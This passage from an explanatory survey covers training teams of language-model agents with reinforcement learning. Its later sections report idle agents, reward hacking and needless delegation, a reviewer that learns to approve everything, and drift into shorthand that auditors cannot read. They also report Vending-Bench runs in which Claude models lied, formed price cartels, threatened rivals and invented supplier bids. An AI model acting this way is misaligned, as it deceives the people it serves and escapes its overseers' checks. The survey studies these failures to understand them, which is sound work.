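The Conductor averaged 77.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single worker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 87.5% against 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 2.5-point average lead over GPT-5 comes from picking the right worker. Sending each benchmark to the worker that was best at it would have averaged 75.8%, which accounts for about 1 point of the lead, and picking well for each question might account for more.

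The wording of the instructions seems to matter too. Nielsen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Conductor in the same way, and it chose the same workers about as often as the larger one did. The larger one still did better on programming problems, which the researchers attribute to its better instructions. The Conductor's plans averaged three steps, so it used more worker calls than a single model answering once, but it still beat workers that had up to five chances to revise their own answers.

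The basic Conductor finishes its plan before any worker starts, so it can't respond to a bad answer. After further training, a second version could read its team's answer and write a new plan. Its score on BigCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 37.8% to 40.0%. According to Sakana AI's summary of the paper, the company now uses this research in a commercial product called Fugu.

### Kimi's agent swarm

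Moonshot applied the same idea to an orchestrator that acts while its team is working. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, the orchestrator can use tools itself or create subagents, wait for their results and then decide what to do next. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Training treats their reports like search results, which the orchestrator reads but doesn't have to improve.

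Moonshot froze the subagents because training could become unstable if they and the orchestrator all learned at once. It would also be hard to assign credit, since the final answer, right or wrong, doesn't show which subagents did their jobs well. To save computing power, the company first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

Even so, the orchestrator tended to fall into what Moonshot calls *serial collapse*, in which it stopped delegating and did everything itself. This is easy to imagine early in training. An orchestrator that splits tasks badly will do worse with subagents than without them, so training makes delegation rarer before the orchestrator has had a chance to get good at it. Moonshot countered this with extra reward terms:

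r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, is a bonus for creating subagents. By itself, it would encourage reward hacking, because an orchestrator could collect it by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do. The second term therefore rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the task. An orchestrator might still earn both bonuses by assigning many trivial subtasks, but Moonshot gradually reduced the bonus weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so by the end only the task result counted.

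The company also limited how long a run could take, using a measure that favors good division of labor. It counts *critical steps*, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + longest subagent's steps)

Suppose a search needs 60 steps, and the orchestrator spends one step assigning the work. One subagent would take 61 critical steps. Three subagents with 20 steps each would take 21. If the orchestrator instead split the work into 40, 10 and 10 steps, the count would be 41. Adding ten more subagents with five steps each would not change that count, because the slowest subagent would still need 40 steps.

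The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, the web search test, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, it scored 79.0% against 72.7% and reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. Much of the BrowseComp gap came from the single agent running out of context. When the harness discarded the agent's old history as its context filled up, the single agent scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. These comparisons also don't show how well the same swarm would have done with an untrained orchestrator, but Moonshot reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

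*SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators and measured how many subagents they ran at once and how much time this saved. K2.5 ran the most subagents, but it did not save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The researchers concluded that time savings depend more on avoiding unnecessary waiting and repeated work than on the number of subagents. A Qwen model also ran unusually many subagents, so K2.5's old bonus for creating them may not explain its high count.

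Later Kimi models have larger swarms, but Moonshot has announced no change in how it trains them. K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6, and Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* explains that training still changes only the orchestrator. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page that covers the newer K3, lists the same limits and training method. Kimi's K3 launch announcement (2026) gives an example with more than 20 subagents working at once but doesn't discuss how the company trained the swarm.

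### Training the members together

Frozen subagents can't learn to write reports that suit their orchestrator. Joint training removes this limit, and MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimization) is one of the simpler methods. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own weights and trained them all on one shared reward.

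In older research on games and robots, centralized training often used a *critic*, an extra network that saw what all the agents saw and did and estimated how well the team would do. Liu and colleagues argue that critics scale poorly when an action can be any piece of text. MAGRPO uses the average of a group of attempts instead. If the team makes G attempts and attempt g earns a total reward of R_g, its advantage is

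A_g = R_g − (R_1 + … + R_G) / G

This is the earlier formula without the division by the standard deviation, so scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. When a task has several turns, R_g counts the rewards from the current turn to the end. Training then adjusts the weights θ_i of each agent i to increase

the average over attempts of A_g · log π_θi(a_i,g | h_i,g)

Here a_i,g is what agent i wrote in attempt g, and h_i,g is the history it could see at the time. Increasing this quantity makes the agent's text more probable if the advantage A_g is positive and less probable if it is negative. The advantage is the same for every agent because it comes from the team's result. The history includes only what agent i could see, so after training the agent can work without seeing what the others see.

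Liu and colleagues tested this on Python problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, each with 3 billion weights. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function, at the same time and without communicating, so the main agent had to guess what the helper function would do. The reward had four levels: whether both functions existed, whether the code was valid Python, what share of the tests it passed, and a bonus if the main function made proper use of the helper. A team earned points at one level only if it had met the requirements of the levels before it.

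The first test set, HumanEval, has 164 problems, but some are too simple to be worth splitting. The researchers therefore built a second set, CoopHumanEval, from problems that two agents could reasonably share. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 7 billion weights | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 66.7 |
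| Two prompted agents, no communication | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two prompted agents, main agent sees the helper function | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two prompted agents, one round of discussion | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Two trained agents, no communication | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two trained agents, second turn with error messages | 68.4 | 75.0 |

The effect of training is clearest in the pairs that did not communicate, where trained agents scored 19 points higher than prompted ones on HumanEval and 31 points higher on CoopHumanEval. Some of this gain could have come from each agent becoming a better programmer, but similar training improved the single larger model by only 1 to 3 points, so most of it probably came from learning to fit the two functions together. Even without communicating, the trained agents did better than prompted agents that could see each other's work.

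The case for using two agents at all is weaker. On HumanEval, the trained pair did worse than the single model until it got a second turn with error messages, which the single model did not receive. After training, the pair used the helper function properly far more often, but training directly rewarded this. The division of labor was often cautious, with the helper function doing the main work and the main function adding a backup in case the helper failed.

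Joint training is also harder to keep stable, because each agent adapts to partners that are changing too. A helper may learn to return a list just as the main agent learns to expect a single number. According to Zhang, the Dr. MAS project found that group-relative training of teams could become unstable unless the algorithm computed the mean and standard deviation separately for each agent.

### Who deserves the credit?

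MAGRPO's shared advantage leads to the credit-assignment problem that Moonshot wanted to avoid. For example, a searcher and a writer might make four attempts at the same question, with the algorithm dividing by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Searcher | Writer | Score | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the key document | Uses it correctly | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Does nothing | Answers correctly from memory | 1 | +1 |
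| 3 | Finds the key document | Misreads it | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Does nothing | Guesses wrong | 0 | −1 |

In attempt 2, the algorithm reinforces the searcher for doing nothing as strongly as it reinforces the successful search in attempt 1. In attempt 3, it discourages a good search because the writer misread the document. Searching and doing nothing each received +1 once and −1 once, so overall this group of attempts doesn't train the searcher to favor either.

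More attempts help if searching improves the team's chances of success. Suppose the team succeeds 60% of the time when the searcher works and 50% when it doesn't. Each attempt scores only 0 or 1, so it would take about 400 attempts, half with the searcher working and half without, to clearly distinguish that difference from chance. If the writer could always succeed alone, searching would make no difference to the score, and training could leave the searcher idle.

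Zhang argues that a shared final reward becomes less informative about any one decision as runs get longer. A run with hundreds of subagents and thousands of tool calls still produces only one final score.

A more direct way to assign credit would be to replay an attempt with one agent's action changed and see whether the score changes. This usually takes a lot of computation, since the team may have to redo everything that came after the action. Only one of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, which runs to May 2026, estimated credit for individual messages by this kind of comparison. An orchestrator's decision to create a subagent poses the same difficulty, because the log doesn't show what would have happened if the orchestrator had carried on alone.

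Other methods use the available evidence of which agents contributed. Zhao and colleagues' method, AT-GRPO, adds a local reward for each agent. Unlike Kimi's method, *From Delegation to Coordination* (November 2026) trains an orchestrator and its subagents together on web research. It passes the team's advantage to the subagents according to how much their reports contributed, so a subagent whose report was useless should get little credit for the team's success.

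### Rewarding informative messages

In some tasks, it's possible to calculate exactly how much a message helped. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) describes training on such tasks. Two to four agents choose among four options, each rated poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1) on five attributes. The option with the highest total is correct, but each agent sees only some of the ratings. In some of the tasks, the ratings all the agents see favor the wrong option, much as in Anthropic's experiment with job candidates.

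Since there are only so many ways to fill in the missing ratings, a program can calculate the probability that each option is best, given what an agent knows. Chen and colleagues define *team surprisal* as

Φ = − sum over agents of log₂ P(correct option | what the agent knows)

Φ is high when the agents have little reason to pick the correct option, and zero when they all have enough information to be certain of it. A message's value is the number of bits by which it lowers Φ. For example, suppose agent 1 reports a rating that only it has seen, and this raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for agents 2 and 3. Each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits. Repeating it would be worth nothing, because the listeners already know the rating.

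An agent could also lower Φ by inventing a rating that favors the correct option. To prevent this, the method gives a statement a positive reward only if it's true and the agent had seen the rating or heard it from a teammate, and it penalizes fabricated statements. It doesn't penalize true statements for being temporarily misleading, as when an agent mentions the one bad rating of the best option. Every statement also incurs a small deduction, to discourage chatter.

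Asking a question doesn't lower Φ by itself, so the program scores the question by how much a truthful answer would help. Each agent also answers privately and is rewarded for choosing an option that is likely given what it knows and for adding up the ratings correctly. These rewards matter because a team gains little from shared information that its members ignore.

One model plays all the agents. At each turn, it writes several possible messages from the same point in the conversation. The program scores them all and picks one at random to continue the discussion. If one agent searches for information and another writes the answer, the program would compare a useful report from the searcher with silence at the same point, instead of waiting to see whether the writer got the answer right. An agent therefore earns the reward for sharing only when its message is useful, whether or not the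 team succeeds.

Chen and colleagues trained three small open models this way and tested them on seven other kinds of teamwork, including puzzles and questions whose answers were split across documents. For comparison, they also trained the same models in the same environment but rewarded only the team's final result.

| Model | Average gain, final result only | Average gain, information rewards |
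|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

The gains are modest, and on some tasks they're smaller than the variation between test runs. But all three models improved on average on every task, which suggests they learned something about sharing information that applies beyond tables of ratings.

The researchers also had a model label the conversations using Cemri and colleagues' list of failures. After training, agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, and went ahead without needed clarification in 32.0%, down from 36.4%. They withheld information about as often as before (18.7%, compared with 18.5%), even though they disclosed more of their private facts on one of the tests. They failed to recognize when to stop in 22.4% of conversations, up from 18.5%.

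The main obstacle to using this method more widely is that it needs a task in which a program has all the facts and can calculate what each one is worth. Nobody can list every possible state of a software project or a contract negotiation. For such work, developers would have to hope that habits from simple training tasks carry over, or have another model rate how useful each message was.

### What people still decide

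Even joint training leaves much of a team's design to people. Liu and colleagues chose to use two agents and to have one write the helper function. The Conductor can assign roles more freely, but only within plans of up to five steps and among the workers available. At first it seldom used the open models, because the proprietary ones were better at most tasks. After Nielsen and colleagues trained it further with a random selection of workers for each question, it could combine open models alone to beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%.

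People also decide who can communicate with whom. Kimi's subagents work separately and report to the orchestrator, so training can't teach them to warn one another about a dead end. *s³* (2026), a study of training whole swarms on a shared reward, compares swarms that can exchange messages with swarms that can't. It also tests a version in which each agent earns a reward for its own success instead of the team's.

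Teams are also rarely trained to decide when to stop. Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which agent to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Zhang found methods for training the first four but none that explicitly trained the last. A step limit or a rule in the prompt often determines when the work ends.

The choice of training tasks can shape how a team coordinates without any explicit instruction. Moonshot trained its orchestrator on tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limits on steps and tool calls, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts included no instruction to work in parallel. An orchestrator trained on these tasks gets much less practice at recognizing when a job is better left to one agent.

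How the team is scored may matter most, as another experiment by Liu and colleagues illustrates. Two small models each summarized a Reddit post, one briefly and the other in detail. The reward was based on whether the summaries had suitable lengths, how many words they shared and how many transition words they used. After training, the pair earned 94.5% of the possible reward, compared with 23.2% for an untrained pair working in the same way. The researchers describe these measures as simple stand-ins for a better reward. None of them compares the summaries with the post, so summaries of a different post could have scored just as high.

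## Failures that training introduces

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earned a high score, including habits that the developers never wanted and may not notice. Because these habits are in the weights, rewriting the prompt may only partly suppress them. Researchers have observed some of these faults in trained teams, while others are only plausible so far. Several also occur in prompted teams.

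### Agents that stop contributing

A shared reward can leave an agent idle, like the searcher in the earlier credit-assignment example. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such "lazy agents" in a real two-agent team and traces part of the problem to a less obvious cause than the shared reward.

The researchers studied ReMA, an existing method for training a pair of agents on mathematics problems. One agent plans and checks progress, the other does the calculations, and they take turns. Both have the same weights but different role prompts, and every turn gets the same credit for the final answer. To measure an agent's contribution, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of its messages and recorded how much the probabilities of the next message changed, taking a very small change to mean that the blocked message had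 contributed little.

Before training, the planning agent and the calculating agent both had substantial influence. During training, the calculating agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. It often returned a blank response or repeated the plan, which left the planning agent to solve the problem alone. A prompt that discouraged trivial responses narrowed the gap in influence but didn't close it.

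The table gives average scores, in percent, over seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

| System | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted pair | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Pair trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Single agent trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Pair trained with the researchers' revised method | 58.4 | 62.5 |

ReMA improved the pair on average, but training a single agent worked better. On the MATH500 benchmark, the smaller pair scored 75.0% before training, 74.4% after it, and 75.6% with the added prompt. Those differences are only three and six problems out of 500, so the loss of influence is much stronger evidence of idleness than the change in score.

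The less obvious cause is in ReMA's training formula, which divides each turn's effect on the model's weights by the number of turns in the attempt, to stop long conversations from dominating. Suppose a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both have an advantage of +1. Each turn is multiplied by 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the short attempt's turns three times as strongly. Early in training, attempts with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so when they had a positive advantage, their turns were reinforced more strongly.

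Zhang and colleagues write that the division favors short attempts among failures too. But under their formula, training discourages a short failure's turns three times as strongly as a longer one's. The division should therefore encourage idling mainly where idle attempts already score above average.

The revised method drops the division, gives extra credit to messages that influence the next step, and lets the calculating agent discard its earlier work and restart. With these changes, both agents' influence grew during training. ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after 150 training steps, while the revised method stayed stable. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the smaller pair scored 52.3% with the full method, 47.9% with the division restored and 45.3% without the credit for influence. That credit can also go to misleading messages, since they too can change the next step,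 but the reward for a correct answer should limit the damage.

Other remedies estimate how much each agent contributed to the result. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes measuring how the result would change if one agent's contribution were removed and the other agents stayed the same. An idle agent would get no credit, but some useful agents might also get none. If two searchers both find the key document, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit for the search. A *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over the possible combinations of teammates and would give each searcher half the credit. But the number of combinations grows rapidly, from 512 for nine agents to more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. According to Zhang's survey, even approximate versions are unworkable for teams of industrial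 size.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that a shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but adds noise from its teammates' luck. The contribution signals they study keep the same average direction, so they can help only by reducing the noise. In a preregistered experiment with nine agents, agents trained with one such signal learned faster than with the shared reward and tolerated weight changes twice as large. More attempts would also reduce the noise, but they wouldn't correct a bias in the training formula like the one in ReMA.

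Some developers don't assign credit to individual agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on one collective advantage and lets the agents learn their own roles and hierarchy. It cites older research on the video game StarCraft, in which agents trained only on the team's reward did as well as agents trained with more elaborate credit assignment. A shared reward therefore doesn't always produce idle agents. Training isn't always the cause of idleness either, since many agents in Paliskara and colleagues' large prompted teams were idle. The evidence that training caused it in ReMA is that both agents were contributing before training began.

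### Teams that satisfy only the score

A team can also be busy in ways that raise its score without serving its purpose. Needless delegation is the simplest case. According to *Avalon-M1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4.1-Flash model with a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay, in addition to the reward for the team's result. A made-up example shows what could go wrong with such a reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, using more than one agent earns 0.1, and each minute costs 0.01. A single agent and a team of three both take four minutes and are right 90% of the time. Their average rewards are

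single agent: 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86

team of three: 0.90 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.96

Training would favor the team, although it does about three times the work for the same result. The time penalty doesn't prevent this, because the agents work in parallel. Removing the bonus would make the two rewards equal, so training still wouldn't favor the single agent. Adding a penalty of 0.02 per agent would then give the single agent the higher reward, 0.84 to 0.80. DeepSeek may have chosen its reward terms to avoid this problem, and Moonshot reduced its bonus for creating subagents to zero before training ended.

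The SwarmBench comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Moonshot's reward, so it is hard to tell whether training has made any real team delegate needlessly. Prompted orchestrators can also delegate needlessly, as early versions of Anthropic's Research feature did.

A team can also hack its reward in ways that a single agent can't. Suppose a programmer and a reviewer both earn a point whenever the reviewer approves a program. The reviewer can earn the most by approving everything, and the programmer then has no reason to write good code. The agents don't have to agree on this, because training strengthens each habit separately. The usual remedy is to base the reward on something the team can't influence, such as the trusted tests that Zhao and colleagues used.

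Even a score from outside the team can reward the wrong behavior if it omits something important. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing-budget test, interfering with other users' jobs was usually associated with a higher score. Training a team on that score with reinforcement learning would probably make the interference more common, and the reward would work against any rule in the prompt that prohibited it. Penalizing each unauthorized action would help if the software could reliably detect such actions.

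### Messages that people can't follow

Penalizing agents for the text they produce discourages waste, but it also pushes them toward shorter messages. Message length matters especially in a team because, as *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) points out, every later agent reprocesses each message in a shared history. If ten later turns include a 1,000-token message, reading it takes 10,000 tokens in total. The paper's method, which gives messages a fixed structure, reduced token use by 38.7% on average without hurting performance.

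Training may shorten messages in ways that nobody designed, so people may be unable to read them as they could a structured message whose format they know. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes OPTIMA, which trains teams to communicate briefly and clearly and reduced token use by up to 88.5% on mathematics problems. Rewarding clarity as well as brevity is a sensible precaution, but the token savings don't show whether a person could still follow the conversation.

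Training agents together can make their messages diverge from human language, a problem that predates large language models. In 2017, a Facebook team saw this happen when it trained two agents to bargain over objects and let both learn at once. The team prevented it by keeping one agent fixed. When training rewards only the outcome, a private code that both agents understand works as well as English, and it earns more reward if it is shorter and training penalizes long messages.

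Current language models start with a much stronger command of English, but reinforcement learning can still change how they write. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to imitation learning, which trains a model to copy examples. The researchers prove that imitation can shift a model's language only by a limited amount, that reinforcement learning has no such limit, and that limiting the drift during reinforcement learning also limits the expected reward. In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than imitation when the task was new to the model.

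Models that started from the same weights and trained on the same task drifted toward different shorthand, so someone who learned to read one model's shorthand might have to start again with the next. This research appears to cover only single models, so it doesn't establish that teams develop private codes. Joint training could make drift worse, since agents can learn to understand each other's abbreviations, or it could slow drift if they need ordinary words to coordinate with new partners.

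A commercial model's chain of thought shows signs of a related change. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and contained more jargon. The model writes this text for itself, and Anthropic didn't attribute the change to training for teamwork.

Shorthand can also come from prompts. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) presents a method that gets models to communicate in compact symbols without changing their weights. The researchers warn that the symbols may make auditing harder and suggest having a smaller model write a readable explanation. An auditor would then have to trust that the explanation matched the original. A developer can remove the instruction that produced prompted shorthand, but removing a trained habit may take further training. Agents might also hide messages in text that looks ordinary,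 and a person reading the conversation would then have no obvious reason to suspect anything.

### Rivalry between agents

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that a *winner-take-all* reward, which goes only to the agent whose answer the system uses, gives agents the wrong incentive, because an agent can gain by taking reward from its teammates. This reward might otherwise seem a natural remedy for idle agents.

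Suppose agent A is right 90% of the time and agent B 60%, and the system uses B's answer on 20% of questions. The team is then right on 84% of questions. If B earns 1 point each time its answer is used and correct, it averages 0.12 points per question. If B learns to write more persuasively and the system picks it half the time, B's average reward rises to 0.30, but the team is right only 75% of the time. Training B on its own reward would encourage this, even though both agents are supposed to serve the same user.

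Agents can also learn rivalry from training that has them deal with opponents. The most prominent possible example comes from Vending-Bench, a set of business simulations by Andon Labs. In Vending-Bench 2, one agent starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other. The Arena prompt itself encourages rivalry. In the part that Anthropic published, agents are told to earn more than their rivals and warned that only the most profitable will keep operating after a year.

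Several Claude models went far beyond ordinary competition. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund but didn't pay it, and that in the Arena it fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Andon Labs also found deceptive and power-seeking behavior in Opus 4.7.

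Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that testers could no longer find the deception or the power-seeking. Price-fixing became less frequent but didn't disappear. In one run, Opus 4.8 wondered in its reasoning whether it would be reported for colluding, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they left the cartel. When it refused to collude, it seemed more worried about punishment than about whether collusion was wrong.

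The new model was also worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic gave these average final balances for Vending-Bench 2 at two settings for how much the model reasons:

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

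Opus 4.8's balance was 27% lower than Opus 4.7's at high effort and 73% lower at maximum effort. Losing the training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned so much at maximum effort that its context kept filling up, so the harness compressed its history more than twice as often and the model forgot things. Still, the same training seems to have taught Opus 4.7 to resist swindlers and also to act more like a swindler itself.

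Anthropic knows what it trained its models on, so its explanation deserves some weight. But Opus 4.8 may differ from Opus 4.7 in many other ways, and Anthropic didn't report a comparison between two models that differed only in this training. Its explanation also concerned Vending-Bench 2, where the agent has no rival machines to compete with, so applying it to the Arena requires a further assumption. There is stronger evidence that the training caused the lying than that it caused the cartels, which continued after Anthropic removed that training. The competing shops in Anthropic's August study also colluded when told only to maximize profit.

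Results from later models weaken the case further. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it. In the Arena, competing against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one to initiate price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

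In May, Anthropic said it was working on new training to improve its models' business skills while keeping their behavior ethical. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids. The new training may have had a similar side effect, or capable models told to maximize profit may tend to discover these tactics anyway.

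Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had called it the company's most aligned model so far on its automated behavioral audit. Both results can be accurate, because a model can behave well across a broad audit and still lie in a long competition for profit. In the Mythos Preview system card that April, Anthropic acknowledged that its testing of agents in long-running competition was still limited.

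## Reliability when prompted and trained teams are compared

Prompted and trained teams share many of the failures described so far. Counting failures can't show which kind of team is more reliable, because the teams used different models on different tasks. A direct comparison keeps the models and tasks the same and changes only the training.

### What a fair comparison needs

The trained and prompted teams should have the same base model, roles, tools, tasks and token budget. The budget matters because generating more text often improves a team's results by itself. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents beat teams on questions with several reasoning steps when both have the same budget of reasoning tokens. Reinforcement learning gives a trained team thousands of attempts to improve, so a prompted team with hastily written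 role prompts is a weak baseline.

Even then, a trained team may win only because its members got better at their own jobs. Suppose a team succeeds only when its planner and programmer both do their parts correctly, each does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The team succeeds 49% of the time. If each practises alone and reaches 85%, the team succeeds 72% of the time, although neither has learned anything about working with the other.

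Two more controls help here. A single agent trained on the same tasks shows whether the team is worth having at all. A team whose members trained separately shows how much comes from individual skill. In the earlier notation, with the same prompts p, the gain from learning to work together is

J(θ_together, p) − J(θ_alone, p)

where θ_together is the weights after joint training and θ_alone is the weights after separate training.

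### Joint training with AT-GRPO

Zhao and colleagues included most of these controls in *STRONGER-MAS*. Their training method, AT-GRPO, fixes a problem with using group-relative advantages in teams. These advantages are calculated by comparing attempts, which is fair only if the attempts start from the same prompt. In a team, the prompts soon differ because they include what the agents have done so far. Suppose a coder starts its second turn with a program that passes 10% of the tests and improves it to 40%. In another attempt, the coder starts that turn with a program that passes 80% and leaves it alone. Comparing the final scores would favor the second attempt, even though the coder improved the program only in the first.

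AT-GRPO therefore compares outputs for one agent and one turn at a time. On its turn, each agent writes four candidates from the same prompt. The software scores them and calculates each one's advantage within the group. It then carries out the highest-scoring candidate, and the next agent continues from there. This assumes that the candidate with the best immediate score is also the best for the final result, which is more plausible for a program with tests than for a negotiation.

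The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. The programming team was the coder and tester described earlier. In mathematics, one agent reasoned and the other wrote Python. In the puzzles, one agent wrote code to find a solution, and the other checked the output and chose the moves. The table gives the percentage of problems the larger model solved. In the AT-GRPO column, each role has its own weights.

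| Test | Single agent, prompted | Single agent, trained | Team, prompted | Team, ordinary group-relative training | Team, AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4×4) | 48.0 | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path (routes through a grid) | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
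| APPS (programming) | 30.2 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 15.8 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 20.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 55.0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.6 |

AT-GRPO beat the prompted team on every test, but by very different amounts. The gain was 82 points on Sokoban, 0.5 on CodeContests and 0.1 on OlympiadBench. With the smaller model and separate weights, the team's OlympiadBench score fell slightly, from 35.9% to 35.2%, and its AIME 2024 score didn't change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the base models had already had extensive training in mathematics and programming, which left less to gain. (An appendix to the paper gives the untrained Sudoku and Sokoban scores the other way round, so one of the two tables probably has the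 labels wrong.)

The larger team did worse on all six programming and mathematics tests after ordinary group-relative training than when it was only prompted.

The single-agent columns give a less fair comparison. In the puzzles, the single agent only chose moves and had no partner writing search programs. In mathematics, it had no Python. Training the team on programming also took about twice as long per step as training the single agent.

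An extra experiment with the smaller model on Plan-Path gives the best evidence that the agents learned to work together. The prompted team solved 10% of the tasks, a team whose members had trained separately solved 16%, and the jointly trained team solved 96%, so training together accounted for 80 percentage points of the gain. When the researchers swapped the two agents' trained weights, the score fell to 6%.

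In one Sokoban example before training, the coding agent worked out a correct path for the box, but the planning agent tried to walk that path itself and hit a wall. After training, the planning agent walked around behind the box and pushed it.

The reward during training included hints, such as whether a move was on a shortest path. Without the hints, scores fell by at most four points on the three puzzles, so the hints don't explain the gains.

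Tools can matter more than training. Using the small model Phi-3-mini on a set of school mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues' untrained team scored 84.4%, and a team trained with an earlier method, MAPoRL, scored 81.0%. The untrained team had an agent that could run code, while MAPoRL's agents debated in identical roles.

### When one trained agent is enough

A stricter test comes from Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* They trained three kinds of team on mathematics and programming, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights:

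- a generator whose answers an evaluator can send back for revision
- three voters and an agent that combines their answers
- an orchestrator that writes a plan, three workers that each attempt the problem, and an agent that writes the final answer

They also trained a single agent and put copies of it in every role of the untrained teams.

Every trained team beat its untrained version. But in the second and third designs, copies of a single trained agent did at least as well as the jointly trained team. For those designs, a developer could train one agent and copy it instead of training the team jointly.

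With separate weights, the generator and evaluator did better than the copies, except on programming with the largest model. On mathematics with the model of 1.7 billion weights, joint training raised the pair's score from 28.7% to 57.6%, while the single trained agent scored 49.9% with one answer. The evaluator had learned to send back answers that hit the limit of 5,120 tokens, and the generator had learned to complete them on the next turn. The two agents were coordinating, but partly to get around the limit. When Zeng and colleagues let the single trained agent write longer answers, most of the gap closed for the larger models. On programming with the largest model, the pair scored 30.3%, below the single agent's 33.3%.

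Differences in the agents' roles help reconcile these results with Zhao and colleagues'. Voters all do the same job, so an agent that is good at the job alone is already a good voter. In Sokoban, the planning agent has to interpret something quite different from what it must produce, and solo practice gives it little chance to learn how to interpret it.

### What untrained teams lose by coordinating

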